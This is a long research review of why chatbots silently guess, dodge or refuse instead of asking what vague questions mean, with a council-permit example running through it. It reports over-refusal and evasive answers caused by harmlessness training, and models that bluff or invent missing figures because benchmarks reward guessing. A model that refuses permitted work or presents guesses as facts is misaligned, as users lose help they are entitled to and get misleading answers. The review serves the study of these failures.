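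The nearest recent evidence is a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on multiple-choice medical questions in *Jev in Medicine* (2026). For 162 of the questions, many of them about an organ that doesn't exist, the correct option was "I don't know or cannot answer". GPT-6 Sol chose that option for 8.6% of them when it reasoned before answering and for 4.3% when it didn't. With reasoning, it got 94.6% of the answerable questions right. The 162 questions were unanswerable rather than underspecified, and the multiple-choice format didn't let the model ask for clarification. Still, the result suggests that a model can become much more accurate without becoming much more likely to abstain.

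Instructions make a large difference. Nobody had told GPT-6 Sol that some questions might have no answer. Griot and colleagues found that the much older GPT-4o recognised only 3.7% of such questions under an ordinary prompt, but 44% to 52% when the prompt warned that they might occur. Training can change the habit too. In *CLEAT* (2026), an agent (a model that carries out tasks for a user) learned to ask for clarification on 85.6% of the vague requests in the IN3 dataset.

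Mahnoor Faisal of the technology magazine XDA gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini five deliberately vague tasks, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz. When she requested a company website, ChatGPT built one at once on its own assumptions, while Claude first asked about the business. Five tasks with no systematic repetition aren't enough to rank the three, but they do suggest that at least one current product sometimes asks.

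### Does retrieved text discourage asking?

Su and Cardie found that models asked even less when they had retrieved context. Averaged over the ten models, the rate of asking for clarification on ambiguous questions fell from 1.2% to 0.4%. Both conditions used the same questions, so this is an experiment, but the counts are very small. Claude Haiku went from about 28 clarifying questions to about 14, and GPT-4o from three to none.

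Their explanation is that a model treats the presence of relevant passages as a sign that the question has an answer, without checking whether the passages support more than one reading. This is an inference, and the labelling test only partly supports it. When given passages, six of the ten models called fewer questions ambiguous, both among those the annotators had labelled ambiguous and among those they had labelled clear, as expected if the passages just made the models more likely to answer "clear". But balanced accuracy rose for nine of the ten, from 56% to 60% on average, so the passages also helped a little in telling the two kinds apart. Seven models called more of the specific rewrites ambiguous when they had passages, which doesn't fit the explanation but would make sense if the passages made the models more likely to detect the other readings.

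A simpler explanation may be that retrieved passages give a model an answer to offer. They raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. Suppose the council's chatbot looks up "renew" and finds the page on parking permits. That page gives a definite date from an official source and doesn't mention library cards or taxi licences. The chatbot can now more easily assume the resident means a parking permit without saying so, and the resident will find its answer more convincing.

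### Do raters prefer a complete reply?

Another proposed cause is how companies turn a raw language model into a chatbot. In part of this process, people called raters read a conversation and say which of two or more possible next replies they prefer. Training then makes replies of that kind more likely. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that a rater who sees only the next reply can't tell whether a clarifying question will lead to a better answer. The reply "You need to renew by 31 March" looks complete beside "Do you want to renew a parking permit, a library card or a taxi licence?" Zhang and colleagues suspect that raters therefore favour complete answers that assume too much, but they call this speculation.

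Zhang and colleagues tested a related idea on three small models that had already learned to ask clarifying questions. Each model wrote six candidate questions for every query, and the researchers ranked the candidates in different ways before training the model further on the rankings. One ranking came from Starling, a program trained to imitate raters using 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. For another, simulated users, each with a particular answer in mind, responded to the candidate question, and a model then answered each user. Candidates ranked higher the more users got the answer they wanted.

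Zhang and colleagues then tested the trained models on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA, scoring them from 0 to 100 on how closely users' final answers matched the ones they had wanted. Ranking by the outcome of the whole conversation raised each of the three models' scores by 5 to 7 points. Starling's rankings raised one model's score by 2.4 points and changed the other two by less than a point, lowering one of them.

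This shows that a program trained on single replies predicts poorly which clarifying question will help. However, the ranking by outcome had an advantage unrelated to looking ahead, since it used the correct answers and Starling did not. The comparison also doesn't test whether human raters prefer an answer to a clarifying question, because every candidate was a question and no person rated any of them. Showing raters one of each would be a simple way to test this.

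### Do benchmarks reward guessing?

Developers compare their models on benchmarks, standard sets of questions with agreed answers. A correct answer usually gets one point, while a wrong answer, "I don't know" and a request for clarification all get zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this grading encourages models to bluff, as it does students who know that a blank earns nothing.

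If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and doing anything else scores zero, so guessing scores higher however small p is. If the three readings of "When do I need to renew?" are equally likely, answering "31 March" scores a third of a point on average, while asking which one the resident means scores zero.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same criticism of four older, widely used benchmarks.

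The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for guessing then becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of one half, a mistake costs a whole point, and the guess about the parking permit loses a third of a point on average. The model would do better to hold back. It would still gain nothing by asking, though, because the benchmark has no user to reply and "I don't know" also scores zero. To reward a clarifying question, a test has to let the conversation continue, as Zhang and colleagues did with their simulated users.

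Kalai and colleagues concede that their formal account of errors leaves out questions whose meaning is unclear, such as when a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. The point about grading still holds, because it requires only that the model be unsure which answer the grader will accept, whether the doubt is about the facts or the question.

The argument's arithmetic is hard to fault, but it shows only how best to score points, not that chatbots guess because developers chose them for their benchmark scores. To establish that, researchers would have to compare models that differ only in how their developers rewarded them.

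### What training does to abstention

The closest thing to such a comparison is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, along with answerable ones for contrast. In one of the unanswerable questions, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without saying what the dog weighs. Kirichenko and colleagues use "abstention" more broadly than this report does, counting any reply that avoids a definite answer, including a clarifying question or a partial answer with caveats.

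Models did well on questions to which nobody knows the answer, but were much less reliable on questions with missing details or false assumptions. They hardly ever abstained on one set of medical cases with information left out. Model size made almost no difference among versions of Meta's Llama ranging from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

Kirichenko and colleagues then looked at reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Developers usually train these models on mathematics and programming problems with checkable solutions. Two of the models had closely related versions without this training, which allowed a fairly clean comparison. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, and abstention fell even on mathematics. Kirichenko and colleagues had made mathematics problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question, but the reasoning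 models often invented the missing figures and solved the problems anyway. Giving one model more room to reason made its answers to ordinary problems more accurate but left its abstention unchanged or worse.

The models' written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. Many products hide or collapse this reasoning, so users may never see these doubts. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks with missing details, therefore gives credit only for requests made to the user, not for private reasoning.

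Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each training step. The models first learned to imitate good replies, then learned from preferences between replies, and finally earned rewards for verifiably correct results. For most kinds of unanswerable question, abstention improved over the first two steps and declined after the third. The decline is what we would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument. The improvement during the second step fits badly with the idea that learning from preferences teaches a model to presume a meaning, though one series of models isn't enough evidence to decide.

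On questions with missing context, by contrast, abstention fell sharply in the first step. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the example replies covered too few questions of this type. If so, models may fail to ask partly because they have had too little training in when to do so. The researchers didn't test this explanation by adding such examples and retraining the model.

All this evidence dates from the first half of 2025, and the finding about reasoning rests mainly on two pairs of models. In the medical test above, GPT-6 Sol abstained slightly more with reasoning on (about 14 questions) than off (about 7). Both results can be true, because switching reasoning off in a finished model doesn't undo its training. But newer reasoning models may no longer abstain a quarter less often.

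### Recognising an impossible question and answering it

If doubts appear in a model's working but not in its answer, the necessary information may be in the model without affecting the answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reached this conclusion about reasoning models and unsolvable mathematics problems. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) looked for the information directly.

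Du and Hu used prompts that break a formal rule, such as a request for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. Models sometimes answer "0". As a model reads a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers, and each list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In each of 11 models, Du and Hu found a single direction in that space along which impossible prompts tend to lie further out than possible ones, even before the model began its reply. When one impossible prompt was compared with one possible prompt, the impossible one lay further along this direction 94% of the time on average.

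Du and Hu then compared this direction with the one that earlier researchers had linked to refusing harmful requests. The average cosine between the two was 0.087, where 1 would mean that they coincide and 0 that they are at right angles. So the models represent that a prompt is impossible, but the mechanism that makes them refuse harmful requests barely responds to this.

A pattern inside a model may not affect its output, so Du and Hu also altered the pattern while four of the models were replying. Pushing a model's numbers along the impossibility direction made it more likely to treat a valid problem as invalid, and pushing them the other way made it more likely to answer an impossible one. The effect was clearest in Mistral-7B, where it was 33 to 44 percentage points larger than the effect of a push in a random direction. In some of the other models, strong pushes mostly produced garbled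 text.

In their comparison of six raw models with the chatbots made from them, the two directions were already almost at right angles before instruction training, which hardly changed the angle. For impossible problems, then, raters and rewards seem to have failed to create a link rather than cut an existing one.

Du and Hu warn against treating all unanswerable questions alike, so what holds for an undefined cotangent may not hold for "When do I need to renew?" An undefined cotangent breaks a rule that the model can apply to the prompt itself, but whether an underspecified question needs clarifying depends partly on what the user has in mind. Du and Hu also tried questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, which are closer to questions with missing details. Pushing the models to treat answerable questions as unanswerable had a weaker effect here, between 4 and 24 points.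 Du and Hu couldn't properly measure the opposite push, because the models almost never abstained on the unanswerable questions even without it.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) gives little reason to expect that operators can catch silent guesses by checking a model's confidence in its answer. In five fairly small models, confidence distinguished correct answers from the rest but barely separated wrong answers to sound questions from answers to questions that had no answer. The council's chatbot could have very high confidence that parking permits expire on 31 March without any information about whether the resident owns a car.

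## Where do evasive answers come from?

People who dodge a question usually have something to lose. *Evasion In Question-Answer Argumentation* (1998) describes speakers who evade to avoid giving up a position they care about or disclosing something they want to keep private. A chatbot can reply "Renewal dates vary" even when it has nothing to hide. Early models gave empty replies because of how they learned to predict text. Later models picked up evasiveness from training meant to make them safe, and some operators write evasive replies themselves.

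### Why "I don't know" was once the likeliest reply

In the mid-2010s, researchers began building chatbots by training neural networks, programs that learn from examples, on millions of recorded exchanges. These chatbots answered each message with the reply they calculated to be most probable, which was very often "I don't know".

*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) attributes evasive answers to scoring a reply only by how probable it is given the message. This scoring could go wrong, for example, in a hypothetical model trained on conversations at a town hall's front desk, where most people who asked "When do I need to renew?" had a parking permit.

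| Reply | Share of replies to this question | Share of replies to all questions | First share divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | 10% | 8% | 1.25 |
| "By 31 March." | 7% | 0.2% | 35 |
| "You have until 31 March." | 6% | 0.1% | 60 |
| "It runs out on 31 March." | 5% | 0.1% | 50 |
| Other replies, each under 5% | 72% | 91.6% | |

The clerks gave the date in 18% of their replies and said they didn't know in 10%. But they worded the date in three ways and always used the same words for "I don't know", so "I don't know" is the most likely single reply. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) points out that it is also plausible after almost any question. A model can therefore assign it a fair probability without understanding much of what the user wrote.

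A model that always chooses the most likely reply uses common phrases more often than they appear in its training data. In the film subtitles that Li, Galley and colleagues used for training, about one line in 220 contained "I don't know". Yet four stock replies, two of which began with those words, made up 32% of the model's output. The model could answer simple messages such as "How are you doing?" but gave the stock replies as messages grew more complicated.

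Their remedy was to subtract something for being common:

score = log p(reply | question) − λ log p(reply)

The size of the penalty is set by λ, and when λ is 0 the score is the same as the old one. When it is 1, the score ranks replies in the same order as the last column of the table, with "I don't know" below all three versions of the date. Li, Galley and colleagues trained their models as before and used the new score only to choose among replies. On Twitter messages, a variant of the new score raised the number of different word pairs from about 11 to about 27 per 100 words. Judges slightly preferred the new replies, though the researchers had told them to favour specific replies.

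In the invented example, the new score ranks "You have until 31 March" highest. That reply would help a permit holder, but it assumes, without saying so, that the resident wants to renew a permit. The formula rewards a close fit between reply and question, and that fit can't show what the resident wants to renew.

### Meena and the score for specificity

Results from Google's chatbot Meena suggest that the training objective was only part of the problem. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained Meena on 40 billion words of social media conversation, only to predict the next word. Versions of Meena that predicted new text better gave more specific replies, and this predictive ability accounted for 94% of the variation in specificity.

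They also changed how Meena chose a reply. It drew 20 replies at random according to their probabilities and kept the most likely of those, instead of searching for the most likely reply overall. When Meena was asked why it liked the ocean, the search method produced several near-copies of "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." The random draws were much livelier, and one described moving to Hawaii to study marine biology.

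Adiwardana and colleagues asked paid raters whether each reply made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" makes sense after "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would suit many other remarks. They showed why the second question matters by building GenericBot, which answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok".

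| | Makes sense | Specific | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenericBot | 70% | 0% | 35% |
| DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| People | 94% | 69% | 82% |

When replies were rated only on whether they made sense, a program with just two replies scored higher than a real chatbot. Judging by the human scores, people are often unspecific too.

A specific reply isn't necessarily useful or true. "Renewal dates vary" might well pass as specific, because it would be a strange thing to say about tennis, but it doesn't give a date. Meena's reply implying that it had been to Hawaii was specific but false. When Li, Galley and colleagues asked their improved model its age, its top reply was "Twenty-eight", which is further from the truth than "I don't know".

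Stock replies had become much rarer even before developers trained models to follow instructions. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 without such training. The smallest gave an informative reply 73% of the time and the largest 98%, where "informative" means potentially relevant, whether true or false. Instruction training then rewarded replies that raters liked, so models no longer produced a phrase just because it was common. If a current chatbot is evasive, the cause is more likely its developer's training or its operator's instructions.

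### How safety training taught evasion

Developers train chatbots to be helpful and also to be harmless, which means not insulting users, hurting them or helping them hurt others. These aims can conflict, and the easiest way to be harmless is to say very little.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that early versions of its assistant gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The paper attributes this to training that emphasized harmlessness too much and helpfulness too little. Increasing the share of training prompts about helpfulness partly fixed the problem.

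Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) traced the evasiveness to the people who had rated replies for Anthropic. When these raters had to pick the less harmful of two replies to a harmful request, they often picked the evasive one, which is unsurprising because few replies are less harmful than "I can't answer that." After one objectionable request, the assistant could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation.

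Bai and colleagues set out to train an assistant that was "never evasive". It would still refuse harmful requests, but it would explain why. They replaced the human ratings of harmlessness with a model's own judgements, in two stages:

1. A model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer in the light of a written principle, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained a model on the rewritten answers.
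2. A model compared pairs of replies and chose the less harmful one according to one of 16 written principles. The researchers combined about 183,000 of these choices with about 135,000 human judgements of helpfulness and trained the assistant on both.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes its trained model as "virtually never evasive" but gives no rate. Versions with too much training tended to give users stock assurances that they were valued and cared for.

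The raters' instructions mattered a good deal. For the new comparisons, Bai and colleagues told raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. Under this rule, the older kind of assistant scored worse on harmlessness in the later stages of training. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was growing more evasive, which the earlier raters had rewarded and the new ones marked down. They had also hired the new raters through a different company, so the instruction may not explain the whole change. Raters have no fixed preference for complete or evasive replies. Zhang and colleagues suspected raters of preferring a complete answer to a clarifying question, while Anthropic's earlier raters, who were judging something different, had preferred replies that hardly answered at all.

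### What safe completions changed

OpenAI had trained its earlier models to comply fully with a request or refuse it, depending on whether they judged it harmful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where this worked badly. o3 gave full technical details for setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the request read like a specification, but replied only that it couldn't help when a request for the same details sounded more suspicious.

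For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to judging the reply instead of the request. The model learned to choose between a full answer, general guidance without the dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the last stage of training, each reply to a safety-related request earned

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a bare "I can't help with that" scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness. It earns 0.1. A dangerous answer that gives the user everything they asked for scores 0 for safety and earns nothing. A refusal with a clear reason and a good alternative might score 0.6 for helpfulness, and so earn six times as much as the bare one.

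Some of the resulting vagueness is deliberate. For example, a question about how car thieves work gets only a broad overview of well-known methods. But in the published example, GPT-5 tells the user which pyrotechnic details it is leaving out and offers to draft a checklist of what to ask the supplier. The user then knows what is missing and where to get it, unlike a user who is told only "Renewal dates vary."

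Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They report that the new training method made replies more helpful, and safer when a request could have a good or a bad purpose. OpenAI was evaluating its own method, using about 9,000 safety-related ChatGPT requests, and a model did much of the grading.

None of that tests how a model handles a vague question, such as a resident asking when to renew a library card. Almost any reply to that question is safe, so a reward of this kind would depend only on the helpfulness score. The scoring models receive the request and the final reply but nothing after that, so, like the human raters, they have difficulty judging a clarifying question.

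### Do current models hedge on harmless questions?

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report how often chatbots hedge or needlessly refuse when asked a vague but harmless question. Su and Cardie counted refusals but had no label for hedging, so a reply like "Renewal dates vary" could have counted as an answer.

The old conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness seems to persist in reward models, the programs that score replies during training. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both. The models trained only on harmlessness did best overall, but they did worse than the helpfulness models on tests where the right response was to answer, such as XSTest, which includes harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. A chatbot trained on the harmlessness models' scores would probably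 refuse too often.

Harmlessness training also made reward models better at marking down replies that looked helpful but were misleading or poor. Besides making replies vaguer, training for caution may therefore make a model less likely to earn a high score with a confident wrong date, though nobody tested this.

Other researchers accept the refusal and try to improve its wording. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes, aiming to add an explanation and constructive alternatives to its refusals without changing which requests it refuses.

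### Evasion by design

Operators can also write evasive answers themselves. Chatbot vendor Aivo's *The power of adding evasive answers in chatbots with artificial intelligence* (2021) advises businesses to prepare "evasive answers" for two situations. If the chatbot has no information on the subject or doesn't recognise the wording, it should apologise and say that it is still learning. If the customer's question is inaccurate, too long or too ambiguous, the reply should help the customer write a better one.

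Many of these replies aren't evasive by the definitions used here. A chatbot without the information can't say more, and a message that explains what was wrong with a question gives the customer something to act on. Aivo quotes "Oops, I don't know how to answer this question" as the reply nobody wants. It doesn't tell the customer that the information is missing or what was wrong with the question.

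Aivo lists three kinds of message that typically cause trouble: those of more than 15 words, those made up only of symbols such as question marks, and those containing only numbers that the chatbot hadn't asked for. "When do I need to renew?" has six words and passes all three checks. "When do I need to renew the parking permit for my second car if I moved house in January?" supplies the missing details but has 19 words, so the chatbot would suggest simpler wording. Customers learn from a length limit to leave out the details that make a question precise, though the limit may have suited the software of the time.

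Aivo's system also collects unresolved questions and counts how often each one comes up so that staff can add answers, which is probably the most useful part of the design. It would miss silent guesses, though, because the system would count a question as resolved if the chatbot gave a confident date. Aivo claims that evasive answers raise the success rate, shorten service times and increase satisfaction, but gives no figures, so the page is weak evidence that such messages worked, though it is good evidence that vendors recommended them.

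A confidence threshold can produce the same kind of message. Many customer-service chatbots score a user's words against a list of topics. If no score reaches the operator's threshold, the chatbot sends a fallback message such as "Sorry, I didn't understand that." Suppose the council sets the threshold at 0.7, and the resident's question scores 0.40 for parking permits, 0.35 for library cards and 0.25 for taxi licences. The resident gets the same fallback message as someone who typed gibberish. If the council lowers the threshold to 0.4, the chatbot gives the parking date without saying that it is guessing. At either setting, the chatbot could offer the three topics in a clarifying question, but one that only applies a threshold doesn't ask.

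Operators also limit the topics a chatbot will discuss. Adiwardana and colleagues note that chatbots built for one subject typically answer anything outside it with a generic apology. *A Multilingual African Embedding for FAQ Chatbots* (2021) describes a Covid chatbot that did this. Three judges rated its replies using the two questions used to evaluate Meena, and on average found 68% sensible and 60% specific. These averages don't separate apologies from other vague replies, such as "Be safe" in answer to a question about protection from the virus.

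The council can reasonably limit its chatbot's topics, since it may not want the chatbot to give tax advice. But if a resident asks about passports, "I can only help with parking permits, library cards and taxi licences" is more useful than an apology and takes no more work to write.

### Why a test of truth rewards saying nothing

A developer who tests only whether replies are true won't notice any of these failings. Such a test encourages evasive answers, whereas the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise encourage guessing.

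Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. They point out that a model could therefore get a perfect truth score by answering "No comment" every time, so they rated informativeness separately. "You smash a mirror" gets 1.0 for truth and 0 for informativeness, because it repeats the question. "I have no comment" gets 1.0 and 0.1. A vague reply that a voodoo doll has "many uses" gets 0.2 for informativeness. On this scale, "You need to renew before it expires" would probably score about 0 for informativeness and "Renewal dates vary" about 0.2, although both are true.

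The two scores can tell very different stories about the same model:

| | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, ordinary prompt | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, told to say "I have no comment" unless certain | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| UnifiedQA, smallest version | 58.0% | 49.2% | 8.0% |
| A person with internet access | 94% | | 87% |

The instruction nearly tripled GPT-3's score for truth, but the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only about three points. GPT-3 with the instruction scored no higher for truth than a version of UnifiedQA about 3,000 times smaller, which gave far fewer useful answers. These models are long out of date, but a model can still raise its score by evading questions on any test that gives full marks for "No comment".

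Informativeness alone is no better as a measure. A chatbot that answered "31 March" without saying it was guessing would score very well, no matter who asked.

### Can a vague reply do less harm?

The same experiment provides the best evidence in favor of evasion. With the ordinary prompt, about 79% of GPT-3's answers were informative and false, the kind most likely to mislead. Telling it to say "I have no comment" cut that to 42% without lowering the share of answers that were both true and informative. Lin and colleagues had picked more than half of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, so declining to answer did little harm here. On easier questions, it would have replaced many correct answers.

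Whether silence is worth it depends on what a mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a guess is right, C the cost of a wrong answer and V the cost of a vague one, such as the time it takes to telephone the council. If a correct guess costs nothing, guessing is better only when

(1 − p) × C < V.

With three equally likely readings, the guess is wrong two times in three. The vague reply therefore does less harm on average if a wrong date is more than one and a half times as harmful as having to make the telephone call. A taxi driver who relies on the parking date and drives without a licence could suffer far more harm than that. Even Bai and colleagues, who wanted to get rid of evasiveness, concede that it could be a virtue in some contexts.

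A vague reply avoids a wrong guess, but so does "I can't give you a date, because I don't know what you are renewing", which also lets the resident fix the problem in one more message. The vague reply is also more misleading. A resident who takes "Renewal dates vary" to mean that there is no fixed date may put off renewing, in which case the reply causes more trouble than a telephone call.

To abstain in this way, the chatbot has to identify what is missing, and the models that Su and Cardie tested didn't always do that correctly. If the council's chatbot wrongly asks for a postcode, the resident loses a little time but is no worse off than if it had answered "Renewal dates vary".

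Occasionally a chatbot shouldn't invite the missing detail. If someone asks when a neighbour's parking permit runs out, the council's chatbot shouldn't say it needs the neighbour's account number. It can still be clear without revealing anything about the permit by saying "I can't discuss other people's permits."

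## How much do missing details harm the answers?

A silent guess does no harm when the chatbot picks the right reading. The harm from missing details therefore depends on how common underspecified questions are and how much worse models do on them. Researchers have tried to measure both.

### How common are underspecified questions?

The best-known estimate comes from *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the AmbigNQ dataset of Google searches. Annotators found more than one answer to 51% of the questions in one test portion, 56% in the other, and 47% in the larger training portion. The training figure is probably lower because only one annotator looked at each question and missed some answers.

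These figures include questions that most people would call clear, like the earlier one about the Apple TV. Min and colleagues note that annotators found many of the ambiguities only when they researched the answers, so probably fewer of the questions would leave a listener unsure what the asker meant.

Huang and colleagues had a language model read each question on its own and judge whether it was underspecified, rather than looking for extra answers. The model flagged 15.9% of a sample from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and 53.4% of FRAMES, whose questions take several steps of research. The low figure for TriviaQA makes sense because quiz writers try to make sure that only one answer fits.

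The definition matters even more than the source of the questions. For *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o labeled 3,580 queries from five collections that developers use to test chatbots, and it could give a query more than one label.

| Label | Example | Share of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | "What is the best team in the league?" | 18.27% |
| Ambiguous | "What is a transformer?" | 1.87% |
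| Subjective | "Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century?" | 18.69% |
| Open-ended | "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" | 76.17% |

Hardly any of these queries are underspecified if only ambiguous wording counts, but most are if every open-ended request counts, even though one summary might suit nearly everyone who asked for it. Malaviya and colleagues also asked three models whether each query needed more context, and all three agreed that 1,881 queries (53%) did.

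About 70% of the queries came from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public tries out chatbots, so this is the closest of the three estimates to ordinary use. A town council still couldn't learn much from it, because people comparing chatbots ask different things from people who need to renew a permit. The council could find out its own rate only from its own chatbot's logs.

### Does completing the question help?

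To find underspecified questions, Huang and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a small model that did best of the ten they tried. It correctly labelled 71% of 855 questions from earlier datasets, about half of them underspecified. It also correctly labelled 77% of a second set of 150 questions, which a linguist on the team had checked by hand against the four types described earlier.

Errors at that rate could distort the shares a good deal. A classifier that mislabelled a quarter of clear questions would label 25% of a dataset underspecified even if every question in it was clear. Qwen3-4B must have done better than that on TriviaQA, but it may have done worse on FRAMES, where it sometimes misclassified hard questions as underspecified. These included the earlier question about a vaccine and one about who was King of Siam during the sixth deadliest single-day terrorist attack in US history.

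GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both did significantly worse on questions labeled "underspecified" than on the rest, in all four benchmarks that Huang and colleagues used. Those questions might just have been harder, so the researchers had each model rewrite them with the missing details added. Each model then answered the other's rewritten questions, so that neither benefited from its own wording.

Their main score, F1, compares the words of a reply with those of the recorded answer:

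F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the reply's words that appear in the recorded answer, and recall is the share of the recorded answer's words that appear in the reply. If the recorded answer is "31 March", the reply "You need to renew by 31 March" has a precision of 2/7 and a recall of 1. The reply is correct, but its F1 is only 44%. Huang and colleagues therefore also had a language model judge how well each reply agreed with the recorded answer.

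| | F1, original question | F1, rewritten | Judge's score, original | Judge's score, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Natural Questions | 37.0% | 57.3% | 58.0% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 34.6% | 51.8% | 42.2% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 75.8% | 83.6% | 84.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o, FRAMES | 24.4% | 41.6% | 27.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Natural Questions | 38.8% | 50.0% | 54.9% | 68.1% |
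| Gemini 2.5 Flash, HotpotQA | 41.2% | 50.6% | 45.3% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, TriviaQA | 76.0% | 74.4% | 84.3% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FRAMES | 37.1% | 46.5% | 42.0% | 54.6% |

F1 rose in seven of the eight comparisons. The largest gain, 20.3 points, was on Natural Questions, the collection of Google searches that AmbigNQ also draws on. Gemini's F1 on TriviaQA fell 1.6 points, which Huang and colleagues attribute to quiz questions already being complete. But the judge's score rose 3.3 points in the same comparison, so Gemini may have just worded its answers differently.

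The question about the richest club in the championship shows how missing details can harm an answer. GPT-4o first answered "Leicester City", while the recorded answer was "Manchester City". It answered correctly when the rewritten question asked which club in the English Premier League had the highest revenue according to the latest financial reports.

Huang and colleagues call these gains an upper bound, because the rewriting model saw the recorded answer and had instructions to make the question fit it. A chatbot's user can supply missing details but can't supply the answer. Some of the published rewrites do much more than a user could:

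- One question asked for an umbrella term covering Rutgers and many Ivy League universities. The recorded answer was "colonial colleges", and the rewrite mentioned "their founding during the colonial period".
- The rewrite of the King of Siam question named the attack and its date, 18 May 1927, which left only the easy part of the question to answer.
- Another question asked for the code name of a landing barge that provided hot meals. The recorded answer, "Operation Neptune", is the name of a naval operation, so the rewriter turned the question into one about the operation. This repaired a fault in the benchmark and added nothing that the asker had left out.

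Huang and colleagues checked that the rewritten questions shared few words with the answers, but a question can pass that check even if the rewriter has done a step of the reasoning. They also rewrote only the underspecified questions. Rewriting the clear ones in the same way would have shown how much scores rise when the rewriter knows the answer and no details were missing. Without that comparison, the table supports the claim that missing details lower scores but gives only an upper limit on how much.

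*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that missing details can greatly reduce accuracy. Each of its 210 questions describes something obscure, using only features that it shares with something better known. An agent that searches the web will tend to choose the better-known one unless it asks a simulated user for more information. The best of 17 models, GPT-5, answered 13.73% of the questions correctly, but the best score with the missing details supplied was 71.50%. Low scores were to be expected, because Deng and colleagues had reworked any question that at least two of three models, including GPT-5, could answer without asking. Yet the models could have done better, since forcing them to ask before answering raised accuracy from 14% to 40%.

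### What do research agents miss?

A deep research agent searches the web and the academic literature over many steps and then writes a long report with citations. Such a report can be partly useful, so researchers can't just mark it right or wrong. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how much of what the user needed was in each report.

The first step was to find out what people leave out of their questions. For two weeks, three junior researchers in electrical engineering, computer science and construction put questions from their own work to the agent DR Tulu. When a report disappointed them, they reworded the question until they were satisfied with the result. This produced 203 pairs of first and final questions, and in 176 of them the final question contained information that the first had lacked. Of those 176 first questions, 45% lacked a limit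 on scope, such as a period, place or population; 37% lacked a precise technical term; and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as which criteria to compare. Some lacked more than one of these.

All 203 questions had failed at the first attempt, so the pairs can't show how often researchers leave out details. Three people asking about their own fields may also leave out different details than other groups do, such as the people seeking medical advice in a trial described later.

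Wen and colleagues then had a model remove the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks, and checked and corrected the results by hand. The stripped questions resembled real first attempts fairly closely, since GPT-4o could tell the two apart only 54% to 58% of the time. DR Tulu, Tongyi-DR and a version of GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's search tools answered both the complete and the stripped questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored every report against what the complete question asked for. The table gives average scores on ResearchQA, the largest of the benchmarks. Each middle column covers only the questions that originally contained that kind of detail.

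| | Complete question | No preferences | No scope | Vague terms | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 79.1% | 69.4% | 61.5% | 56.5% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 61.0% | 49.6% | 46.6% | 44.9% | 21.5% |
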